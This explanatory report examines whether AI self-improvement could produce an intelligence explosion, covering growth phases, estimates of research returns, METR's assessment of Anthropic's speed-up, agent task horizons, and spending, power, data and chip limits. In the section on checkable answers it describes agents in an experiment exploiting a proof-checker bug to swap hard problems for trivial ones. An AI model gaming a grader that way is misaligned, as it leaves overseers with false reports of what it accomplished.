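A minimum generation time limits how fast AI can improve, while a ceiling set by physics, algorithms or a lack of training data limits how good it can get. If both limits apply, Ord expects growth to pass through four phases. The table shows these phases for the hardware example, with a minimum generation time of three months and a ceiling at a million times the starting level.

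| Phase | Years in the example | Time per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Human-paced exponential growth | Up to 2 | 2 years |
| Acceleration | 2 to 3.5 | Falls from 1 year to 6 months |
| Machine-paced exponential growth | 3.5 to about 7 | 3 months |
| Levelling off | After about 7 | Lengthens without limit |

If the last two phases follow a logistic curve, AI reaches half its ceiling after about 7.7 years and 99 percent after about 9.4. Raising the ceiling a thousandfold would delay the midpoint by only two and a half years. In year 6, AI would still be below 1 percent of its ceiling and growing close to 16-fold a year, so the growth rate would give almost no warning of the plateau.

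In this picture, an intelligence explosion is the steep part of an S-curve. Ord doubts that anyone who works on these models believes AI capability will become infinite. They use hyperbolas because these might describe the acceleration better than exponentials do, even if they eventually fail. To refute the prediction of an explosion, a skeptic would therefore have to show that acceleration won't start or that the ceiling is too close for it to go far, not just that growth must eventually end.

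The phases are a plausible sequence, not a forecast. They depend on each loop improving AI by about the same percentage once loops can't get any shorter. If each loop added a fixed amount instead, progress in the third phase would be linear. If the ceiling were low enough, AI could level off during the accelerating phase and never reach the machine-paced exponential.

### What measurements cannot settle

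In Jones's equation, λ and β are constants, so one accurate measurement of r would be enough to tell whether growth accelerates forever. In reality, r can change as AI improves. Ord shows that without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity, because the answer depends on how the loop behaves at every later level of AI. Growth could speed up after a slow period or level off after a fast one.

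Even if Jones's equation were exactly right, it would be hard to measure r precisely enough near the threshold to tell which side it is on. Suppose that λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes a year. Under the equation, AI reaches infinity in year 73 if β is 0.58 (r is about 1.03), but never does if β is 0.62 (r is about 0.97). The first ten doublings take 9.4 years in the first case and 10.7 in the second, a difference that ordinary errors in measuring AI progress could easily hide.

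Small differences in the form of the equation also matter. Moravec's *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003) found that any exponent above 1 produces a singularity, though it arrives later when the exponent is closer to 1. But if the percentage growth rate rises with the logarithm of A instead of a power of A, growth is faster than exponential but A remains finite at every date.

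*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the example of growth rates of 10, 20 and 30 percent in successive months. This pattern would not be a sign of a singularity, because a quantity whose growth rate rises by the same number of percentage points each month never becomes infinite.

Switching to a logarithmic scale can't remove a singularity, since the logarithm of a quantity that goes to infinity goes to infinity too. But even an infinite METR time horizon wouldn't mean that self-improvement loops took no time, because the time horizon doesn't measure how fast a model works.

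Ord still treats accelerating returns as some evidence for an explosion and slowing returns as some evidence against one. Better evidence would include whether the returns themselves are rising or falling, and how far developers can shorten the loop. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, especially for a model's initial training and the reinforcement learning that follows.

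## How strong is AI's self-improvement loop so far?

AI is already speeding up AI research, but as of November 2026 there is no good evidence that the self-improvement loop is strong enough to sustain itself. The best outside estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. A loop could produce that speedup and still be several times too weak to keep accelerating without more chips or people. Estimates of r, the returns to research, fall on both sides of 1, the threshold for the loop to sustain itself.

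### Estimates of the returns to research

To estimate r, researchers compare how fast software improved with how fast the research effort behind it grew. Forethought did this for several areas of machine learning and computer science, measuring effort by the number of human researchers. It concluded that AI software is probably improving faster than research effort is growing, which would put r above 1.

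Some of the best data come from computer vision, where Epoch AI estimated that training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of research effort. For the chess program Stockfish, the figure was only about 0.8. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought study, and Tom Houlden started from the computer-vision figure and adjusted it for a scenario in which AI takes over the research while computing power stays fixed.

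| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting figure from computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training makes models more capable as well as cheaper | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after their initial training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Larger hardware no longer opens up new easy gains | 1.7 |
| Returns fall as software gets closer to its limits | 1.2 |

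Davidson and Houlden gave r a range of 0.4 to 3.6, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, which implies a 58 percent chance (ln(3.6)/ln(9)) that r is above 1. Even if r is 1.2, each doubling of software efficiency would take at least 89 percent as long as the one before, so the acceleration would be gentle at first.

Most of the adjustments are educated guesses, and changing one of them can reverse the conclusion. The second row assumes that doubling training efficiency helps research as much as two doublings in the number of AI researchers. If it helped only as much as one and a half doublings, the final figure would be about 0.9, and progress would slow down.

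### Can extra researchers make up for scarce computing power?

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a million of them might achieve little if they had to share the same computers. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, enough extra research labor can make up for a fixed supply of chips, but if it is below 1, the chips eventually cap the speed of research.

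Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) estimated this elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. Their first method gave 2.58, which would make computing power a minor obstacle. Their second method accounted for how much more expensive experiments at the scale of the largest models have become. It gave about zero, which would make computing power a severe obstacle. Data on four companies isn't enough to show which method is right.

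A formula by Ryan Greenblatt takes a middle position. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives it as

speed of software progress ∝ (labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Research compute is the computing power a company uses for experiments. The elasticity here is exactly 1, so extra labor always helps, but by less and less. If research compute is fixed, progress is 1.5 times as fast with twice the labor, 2.1 times as fast with four times the labor, and about 13 times as fast with a hundred times the labor.

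Greenblatt's formula also implies a lower r. Davidson and Houlden reduced r by a quarter to allow for fixed computing power. If labor and research compute had grown equally fast in the past, the formula would reduce r by 45 percent instead, and their final estimate of 1.2 would fall to about 0.9.

Forethought replies that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so AI researchers could run more experiments on the same chips. It expects limits on computing power and the time needed for training to slow a software explosion, but thinks workarounds could still allow one. The argument depends on whether small experiments can reveal what will work in a large model. If every important idea must be tested at full scale, more efficient algorithms don't help much, because developers also use them to make the full-scale model bigger.

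### METR's estimate for Anthropic

These estimates describe what might happen once AI does all the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looks at what has happened so far. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free for the work.

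*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the team concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised the team.

Scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR got anything from 1.1 to 2.9 when it changed its assumptions about task difficulty, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for this gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

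The choice of baseline period may also exaggerate the acceleration. Epoch AI found that reasoning models have improved faster than others, and Anthropic released its first one only in February 2025, more than halfway through METR's baseline period. Some of the acceleration may therefore come from the switch to reasoning models rather than from AI doing research.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and that it saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

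Tadepalli argues that AI's share is below 50 percent. If AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments, and those chips would have sped up progress too. If AI doubled research labor and Anthropic doubled research compute to match, progress would double under Greenblatt's formula, but the extra labor alone would have raised it only 1.46-fold, accounting for 46 percent of the gain. METR's finding about training compute doesn't fully rebut this argument, because a company can give more chips to experiments without using more to train its main models.

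The disagreement is partly about whether to credit AI with the gains from the extra chips, since Anthropic would have supplied them because AI had made chips more useful. This matters for the strength of the loop because a software explosion on fixed hardware would have the extra labor but not the extra chips. METR's 80 percent could therefore overstate how much AI can do alone.

Outsiders can't resolve this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it was protecting information that could help other developers speed up. METR also relied on records and interviews rather than testing the unreleased models itself.

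Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress in October 2026. A month later, however, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Both statements could be true if the lab needed AI just to maintain its old pace, as chipmakers needed extra researchers to keep up with Moore's law.

### Why estimates of the speed-up differ

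Published figures for how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic range from less than 2 to 12, largely because they measure different things.

| What increased | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer, 2024 to spring 2026 | 8 |
| Researchers' own estimates of their output, March 2026 | 4 |
| Staff's own estimates of their speed at work, October 2026 | 12 |
| Pace of model improvement, METR's estimate, October 2026 | 2 |

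The first two figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which warns that the amount of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. One reason is that coding is only part of the job. If coding had a weight of one third in a researcher's output and other work had a weight of two thirds, eight times as much code would only double the output (8^(1/3) = 2). METR's *Notes* describe Thomas Kwa's argument that, under standard economic assumptions, eight times as much code implies that individual researchers became more than twice as productive.

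The survey figures are weak evidence. In the March poll, Anthropic asked 130 employees how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, than they would have without AI. The median answer was fourfold, but Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had criticized another Anthropic survey for its small sample and question framing, and noted that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a real fourfold gain would be a reason to expect powerful AI much sooner, and asks how long people spent answering. The October figure of 12 came from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji.

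Even if these answers were accurate, they would describe people's work rather than the pace of progress. In Greenblatt's formula, four times the labor with fixed research compute gives 2.1 times the progress, and 12 times the labor gives 3.9 times. METR's estimate of 2 is therefore roughly consistent with a fourfold increase in labor, or a smaller one if Anthropic also increased its research compute.

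The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan distinguishes automating tasks from speeding up progress. An Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, but now try far more ideas. That helps, but an experiment that takes an hour to set up may still have to wait days for a training run, and somebody has to decide whether the result matters.

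Small differences in the estimate can have practical consequences. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of 2. Its private central estimate was just below 2, according to Brinsa, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

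### Which parts of research AI does well

AI companies' own use of AI agents has grown rapidly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that by mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays (each being eight hours of an AI agent running) for every human workday. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay. By October, these figures had reached 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher and $2,400 a day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). This fits the estimate in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* that such spending was doubling roughly every month.

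These numbers measure how much the researchers used AI, not how much they gained from it. OpenAI found that high-level planning was still a tiny part of what the agents produced. A person also had to step in at least once in more than half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex programming tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

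AI does best when somebody else has set the goal and a computer can score the result. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast, and by April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

In another test, Anthropic asked agents to find ways for a weak AI model to supervise a stronger one. Each method's score was the share of a performance gap it closed. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

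*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han et al., 2026) reports a similar strength. AI agents at Anthropic looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in small open models, including deception and flattering the user. The agents' best methods outperformed ideas from 28 experienced researchers. All ten behaviors were measurable, so the agents could try a method, check the score and try again.

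Choosing what to research is harder to score, and models do worse at it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which was better. The best model agreed with the experts' choice 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people and 50 percent for guessing. With 92 pairs, chance could easily move this score by five points either way, so the model was only slightly better than guessing, if at all. Two newer models tested in November did about as well as guessing, and a third did worse.

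Other evidence suggests that models' judgment is improving. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone down an unhelpful path and asked models what they would have done next. The best model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice in 51 percent of cases in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. The increase is informative, but the results don't show that the model has better judgment than a researcher, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly. At OpenAI, interviewees said that people came up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

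It is unclear how much this weakness in judgment will slow progress. Anthropic argues that ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. AI is already good at that. Anthropic also considers a scenario in which more computing power and data can't produce research judgment, so progress follows an S-curve until somebody finds a new approach. It thinks this is unlikely because none of the capabilities it measures has begun to level off.

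Nathan Lambert is more skeptical. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in his AI newsletter Interconnects, he argues that the loop is real but that friction weakens it. Agents are good at improving one number, such as a model's error on a test, while the best researchers balance many goals at once and make many ideas work together. Lambert estimates that getting the last 1 to 3 percent of performance is more than 90 percent of the challenge in the later stages of training.

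Lambert also doubts that companies can use huge numbers of agents well. A researcher gains a lot from managing three or four, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. OpenAI's data are consistent with this so far, since its researchers still have to steer their agents through long tasks. But the objection gets weaker as agents learn to assign work to one another. Lambert expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight, but that isn't yet visible in METR's data, which show time horizons doubling every 3.6 months in 2026.

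### Task horizons inside the companies

In November 2026, Naam compared forecasts based on benchmarks with data on real work at OpenAI and Google. His measure was the length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time. Extending METR's trend with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index gave 26.7 hours for September. The companies' internal data gave about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, so the forecast was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's.

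OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. Without human intervention, its agents completed 23 percent of tasks that take people two to four hours when tested in March, and 46 percent in October. On tasks that take four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. The lower half of the table shows the results of fitting METR's logistic curve to these rates, treating every task in the first group as taking 2.8 hours and every task in the second as taking 5.7 hours.

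| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied horizon at 50 percent success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied horizon at 80 percent success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80 percent horizon comes out close to Naam's figure and barely grew in seven months. The 50 percent horizon is eight times as long and grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months. METR's longest public horizon in November was 27 hours at 50 percent success, or about 12 times OpenAI's. Naam is therefore right that AI does much worse on real research than on benchmarks, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the success rate. (Two groups of tasks are very few for a fit, and the 80 percent figures extend the curve to much shorter tasks than either group contains.)

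Naam discusses the objection that the 80 percent standard is hard to meet if some tasks are impossible. Researchers may ask an agent to fix a bug that doesn't exist or to make an unworkable idea work. If 15 percent of tasks were impossible, the agent would have to succeed at 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. METR's benchmark avoids this problem because its tasks have known solutions.

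The mix of tasks also changed over the year. As The Rundown AI points out, stronger models and better choices about what to delegate could both have raised OpenAI's success rates. People who trust their agents more may also give them harder work, which would lower the rates. Anthropic reported a much higher success rate, 76 percent on its most open-ended tasks in May, but a Claude model judged the results, and Anthropic grouped the tasks by type rather than length. By another of its measures, which also relies partly on Claude's ratings, Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this measure as something the public could track over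 time. The measure would be more useful if other companies calculated it the same way.

### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Naam (2026) estimates in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that the loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* puts that threshold at a 15 percent gain in research productivity per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If Naam's threshold is similar, his estimate implies that each point currently adds about 1.5 to 3 percent, which gives one way to test it.

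METR's results give a similar figure. The index rose by about 17 points a year between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. At 1.9 times that rate, Anthropic's models would have gained about 33 points in the year to October 2026. METR's central estimates imply that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of about 2^0.8, or 1.7, by the end of that year. If AI had contributed nothing at the start, each point multiplied the pace of progress by 1.7^(1/33), or 1.016, a gain of 1.6 percent per point and about a ninth of the threshold.

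Different assumptions make the loop look stronger. If AI had sped up progress 1.2-fold by May and 1.7-fold by November, each point in between added about 2.2 percent to the pace. The threshold might also refer to the productivity of research labor instead of the overall pace of progress. In Greenblatt's formula with fixed research compute, a 2.2 percent faster pace requires 4 percent more labor, a little over a quarter of the threshold. The loop is still too weak under all these assumptions, but in the last case by a factor of about four instead of five to ten.

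METR's doubling is therefore compatible with Naam's weak loop. But Naam's figure describes the loop while people still do an essential part of the work. If AI takes over the remaining tasks, each further improvement could add much more.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). The group defines this roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather keep its AI researchers and lose all its human ones than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. It also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

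METR's report was the biggest single reason for the change. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. Lifland and colleagues then tried several ways of predicting the date:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their main model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
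| Extending the recent improvement in research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in AI's speed-up per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's automation figures | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff's own estimates of their productivity | Mid-2028 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods use METR's estimate and two rely on Anthropic's own reports. The 1.7 figure is also very uncertain. METR's estimate of the total speed-up was 1.4 when it included all developers. If that were the true total and AI accounted for 80 percent of it, AI's contribution would be about 1.3-fold. If the total were 2 and AI accounted for half, the contribution would be 1.4-fold. Either result would be much less surprising given the group's earlier model. In February, before these data existed, a simpler model by METR's Thomas Kwa predicted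 that AI would do 99 percent of AI research by about 2032.

If research judgment keeps improving at its recent pace, the forecast gives a date in 2027, even if the loop isn't yet self-sustaining. That steady improvement is the crucial assumption, and there is much less evidence for it than for steady improvement in programming. The third row relies on the loop getting stronger. Lifland and colleagues infer that recent index points have each added more to research speed than earlier ones did, and they project that increase forward. If they are right, Naam's factor of 5 to 10 would shrink, but they have only about a year of data, most of it from one company.

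## What limits could end AI's growth, and how near are they?

Money is the nearest limit on AI. Growth in spending on computing power must slow before 2030, but effective compute would grow more than fourfold a year even if spending stayed constant. Most of the nearer limits would slow AI down or end one way of building it, while limits that would set a ceiling for every kind of AI are much further away.

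Ord lists six kinds of ceiling on AI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might go from human-level to superhuman ability, lists seven frictions that could slow or stop that progress. The table draws on both lists and orders the limits roughly from nearest to most distant.

| Limit | When it could matter | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Already starting | Slows growth |
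| Power and chip supply | Already starting | Slows growth |
| Human-written training data | Before about 2030 | Ends one method |
| Work that nobody can score reliably | Already, in some fields | Slows growth and may cap some abilities |
| Efficiency of silicon chips | Late 2030s to about 2050 | Ends one method |
| Experiments and chaotic systems | Once thinking is no longer the bottleneck | Slows discovery and caps prediction |
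| Energy and matter within reach | Unknown, probably very distant | Sets a ceiling |

### How long spending can keep growing

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. They multiply three trends, each at least a decade old. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on it, and better algorithms get about three times as much out of the same computing power. The product is 11.25, which they round down because each factor is uncertain. Some estimates of algorithmic progress alone are as high as sixfold a year.

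Investment will run out first. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Amazon expects to spend $220 billion on data centers, chips and other capital in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, for a total of up to $740 billion. World output was $118 trillion in 2025, according to the World Bank's *Gross Domestic Product for World*, and the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* projects $126 trillion for 2026 and $158 trillion for 2031. The table shows what would happen if the four companies' spending grew 2.5-fold every year.

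| Year | Spending (trillions) | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.74 | 0.6% |
| 2027 | $1.85 | 1.4% |
| 2028 | $4.6 | 3.3% |
| 2029 | $11.6 | 8% |
| 2030 | $28.9 | 19% |
| 2031 | $72.3 | 46% |

In 2032 these four companies would be spending more than the whole world produces.

Growth may already have dropped below 2.5-fold. Figures in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) imply that the four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024, so their spending will have grown about 1.7-fold a year since then. AI spending may have grown faster, because some of the money goes on warehouses and other things unrelated to AI. Fitzgerald expects the companies to spend about $1 trillion in 2027, which would be growth of only 1.35-fold.

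Even that will be hard to pay for. The four companies' free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was $62 billion over the year to September 2026, down 70 percent from a year earlier. Going from $740 billion to $1 trillion takes another $260 billion, about four times that cash flow, which the companies will have to earn or borrow. Associated Press' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) reports that the IMF has warned of growing risks from debt, including debt tied to the AI boom. At the end of October, worries about AI spending helped cut the value of the Nasdaq 100 companies by more than $1 trillion in a day.

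How much would effective compute slow down? The next table keeps the other factors at Genewein and colleagues' values.

| Scenario | Growth in effective compute per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Investment grows 2.5-fold | 11-fold | 3.4 months |
| Investment grows 1.35-fold | 6-fold | 4.6 months |
| Investment stays constant | 4.5-fold | 5.5 months |
| Investment stays constant and chips stop improving | 3-fold | 7.6 months |

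Even on a constant budget, companies buy chips every year, and each year's chips are better than the last. Genewein and colleagues use a slightly more cautious figure and expect the computing cost of a given AI task to fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $15,000 in eight years and less than $1,000 in ten.

The lower rows are probably too optimistic, because having fewer new chips for experiments would slow algorithmic progress too. The most useful models might also need much more computing power than today's, which would offset some of the savings. But the table does show why progress would not stop abruptly when spending reached its limit. Investment can rise only so far as a share of the economy, but each dollar could keep buying more. If AI made the economy grow faster, the limit on spending would also rise.

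### Power, chips and public consent

Hardware delays can also hold back companies that have the money. In October, Microsoft cut its planned 2026 spending by $5 billion because other firms were late in delivering computing capacity. Companies now reserve supplies years ahead. According to Fitzgerald, Alphabet has $924 billion in future purchase commitments, more than four times its spending for the year.

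A rough calculation shows why electricity becomes a problem at this scale. In 2023 a leading AI chip, Nvidia's H100, cost about $30,000 and used 700 watts. Alphabet puts about 65 percent of its spending on technical infrastructure into servers and networking. If all four companies spent that share of $740 billion on H100s at the 2023 price, they would buy 16 million chips, which would draw about 11 gigawatts. If their purchases grew 2.5-fold a year, the chips they bought in 2029 alone would draw about 175 gigawatts. The solar panels the world installed in 2025, a record year, produce perhaps 100 gigawatts averaged over day and night.

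These figures are accurate only to within a factor of two or three, because newer chips differ in price and power needs, and cooling takes extra electricity. But the trend is against the companies, since a constant budget buys hardware that needs about 16 percent more electricity each year. Computing power per dollar rises about 1.5-fold a year, while computing power per joule doubles only every 2.7 years, or rises about 1.3-fold a year.

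Adding chips also brings diminishing returns. Genewein and colleagues point out that as models grow, chips spend more of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. People can build more power stations and chip factories and design faster connections, but this takes years, so these constraints slow growth without ending it.

Governments could also slow AI on purpose, after an accident or in response to public anger over jobs or data centers. Genewein and colleagues include deliberate slowdown among their frictions but think economic and military competition could override it, because a country that holds back alone risks falling behind. Such a slowdown would last only as long as governments enforced it. It also can't be forecast from a growth curve, just as China's new solar policy couldn't be.

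### When human-written text runs out

Developers first train a language model to predict text, most of it written by people. The amount of text they use has been growing faster than people write new text worth training on. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers could run out of such text within this decade.

The obvious substitute is text written by AI, but training each model on the unfiltered output of the last one makes performance level off and can make it worse, because errors build up. For the next model to improve, the output has to be better than what the last model would normally write.

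AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go without any human games, shows how a program can learn from its own output. Its neural network suggested promising moves, and a search program looked several moves ahead to find better ones. Developers then trained the network to choose those better moves directly, which made the next search stronger, and the cycle repeated. A language model can similarly spend a long time on a question and then learn to give the improved answer straight away.

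Reinforcement learning and other later stages of training have started to use more computing power than text prediction. Running out of human text would therefore end one method of improving AI, but developers have already moved much of their effort to these later stages. Their weakness is that they need a way to tell good answers from bad ones.

### Why answers that a computer can check matter so much

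In mathematics and code, a proof checker or a set of tests can grade millions of attempts cheaply. If a model solves a hard problem once in 100 attempts and a program can pick out the correct one, developers can train the model on it without anyone writing a solution.

When a model learns from its own attempts, an unreliable grader can fill the training data with wrong answers. Consider a grader that accepts every correct attempt but also 2 percent of the wrong ones. If the model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, the grader accepts that success and about two failures, so two-thirds of the accepted examples are wrong. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, the grader accepts about 20 failures for each success. A grader that is good enough for easy problems can therefore be useless for hard ones, which are the problems that matter for going beyond what people can do.

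Even proof checkers fail sometimes, and the harder a system works to get a high score, the more likely it is to find a flaw in the scoring. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents tried to prove increasingly difficult conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and other agents then used the same trick on problems they had not solved. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organizers and eventually staged a boycott.

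Ord thinks AI could level off in fields that have nothing like a proof checker. If so, even unlimited effective compute would not produce a model better than people at everything.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. The near-chance scores on choosing between safety proposals also support this view. But METR found that models were getting better at hard-to-score tasks too, and the gap can grow while performance on both kinds of task improves, as long as one improves faster. The tests can't yet show whether progress on open-ended tasks will level off.

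How much the lack of reliable scores limits AI depends largely on how well skills carry over from tasks that can be scored reliably to tasks that can't. A model that learns to find its own mistakes in proofs may also get better at finding them in legal arguments. Developers can also use AI to help people grade work, or set goals that are hard to fake, such as a drug that cures patients, though these give very little feedback because each result can take years. For now, the lack of reliable scores is a good reason to expect uneven progress, but a weaker reason to expect a ceiling.

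### Could today's kind of AI run out of ideas?

Ord distinguishes between the limits of intelligence and the limits of one kind of program. The best possible neural network might be far worse than the best possible AI running on the same chips. Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that the current approach is not enough for human-level AI. One gap is that a model stops learning when its training ends, apart from what it can keep in its working text or look up. Researchers may be able to fill such gaps one at a time, as they did when they added reasoning. If they can't, neural networks will have reached the end of their S-curve, and AI will need a successor to them that may not be ready.

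Alexander Lerchner, one of the DeepMind team, raises a deeper objection, that AI trained on human writing may be limited to human concepts. If a modern model were trained on just as much text, but with no science from Newton onward, it seems unlikely that it could reason its way to general relativity without calculus, gravitation or electromagnetism. On this view, AI can combine existing ideas with superhuman speed and memory but can't form new ones from raw observation.

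The thought experiment is less decisive than it sounds, because no individual person before Newton could have worked out general relativity either. People developed it over centuries by making observations and building on one another's results, so a fair comparison would let many models run experiments and keep their notes. In 2026, OpenAI's agents proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force, a question mathematicians had failed to settle for decades. That counts against the idea that AI can only repeat what people already know, but it doesn't refute Lerchner, because people had already stated the problem and supplied the concepts.

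Even if no single model got past roughly human level, companies could run millions of them. Groups of models might do things that no single model can, as groups of people do, though copies of one model would share its blind spots. More copies could also make up for ideas getting harder to find, a trend that raised the research effort behind Moore's law 18-fold. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers after about 15 months, or after about two years on a constant budget. Genewein and colleagues therefore think the rising difficulty may slow research only slightly, at least the part that consists of thinking.

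### How much better chips can get

Researchers can use physics to estimate a limit on the energy efficiency of silicon chips. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) calculated how much computing could be done per joule with CMOS, the type of circuit in almost all current processors. (A joule runs a one-watt device for one second.) They added the energy lost when transistors switch to the energy needed to charge the wires between them. Both amounts depend on quantities that nobody knows exactly, such as the lowest workable voltage and the length of the wires, so they gave each quantity a range and drew random combinations thousands of times.

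The central estimate was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule for calculations with 4-bit numbers. After adjusting for the H100's use of 16-bit numbers, that is about 207 times the H100's efficiency. If efficiency doubles every 2.7 years, chips would reach that level in about 21 years, or around 2044. The estimate could be off by a factor of five either way, so the date could easily be as early as 2037 or as late as 2050.

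Electricity prices suggest a limit at a similar date. The electricity to run an H100 for five years costs about $3,000, while the chip costs $30,000. If chips became free but no more efficient, a dollar would buy only about 11 times as much computing power. If they also became 207 times as efficient, it would buy about 2,300 times as much. If computing power per dollar grew 1.5-fold a year, it would reach that level in 19 years, or around 2042, assuming that electricity costs the same as in 2023.

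Those dates assume that chips keep improving at the usual pace. A faster self-improvement loop would reach its limits sooner. If AI sped up hardware progress until efficiency doubled every three months, as computing speed does in the fast phase of Ord's explosion, the same room for improvement would run out in under two years.

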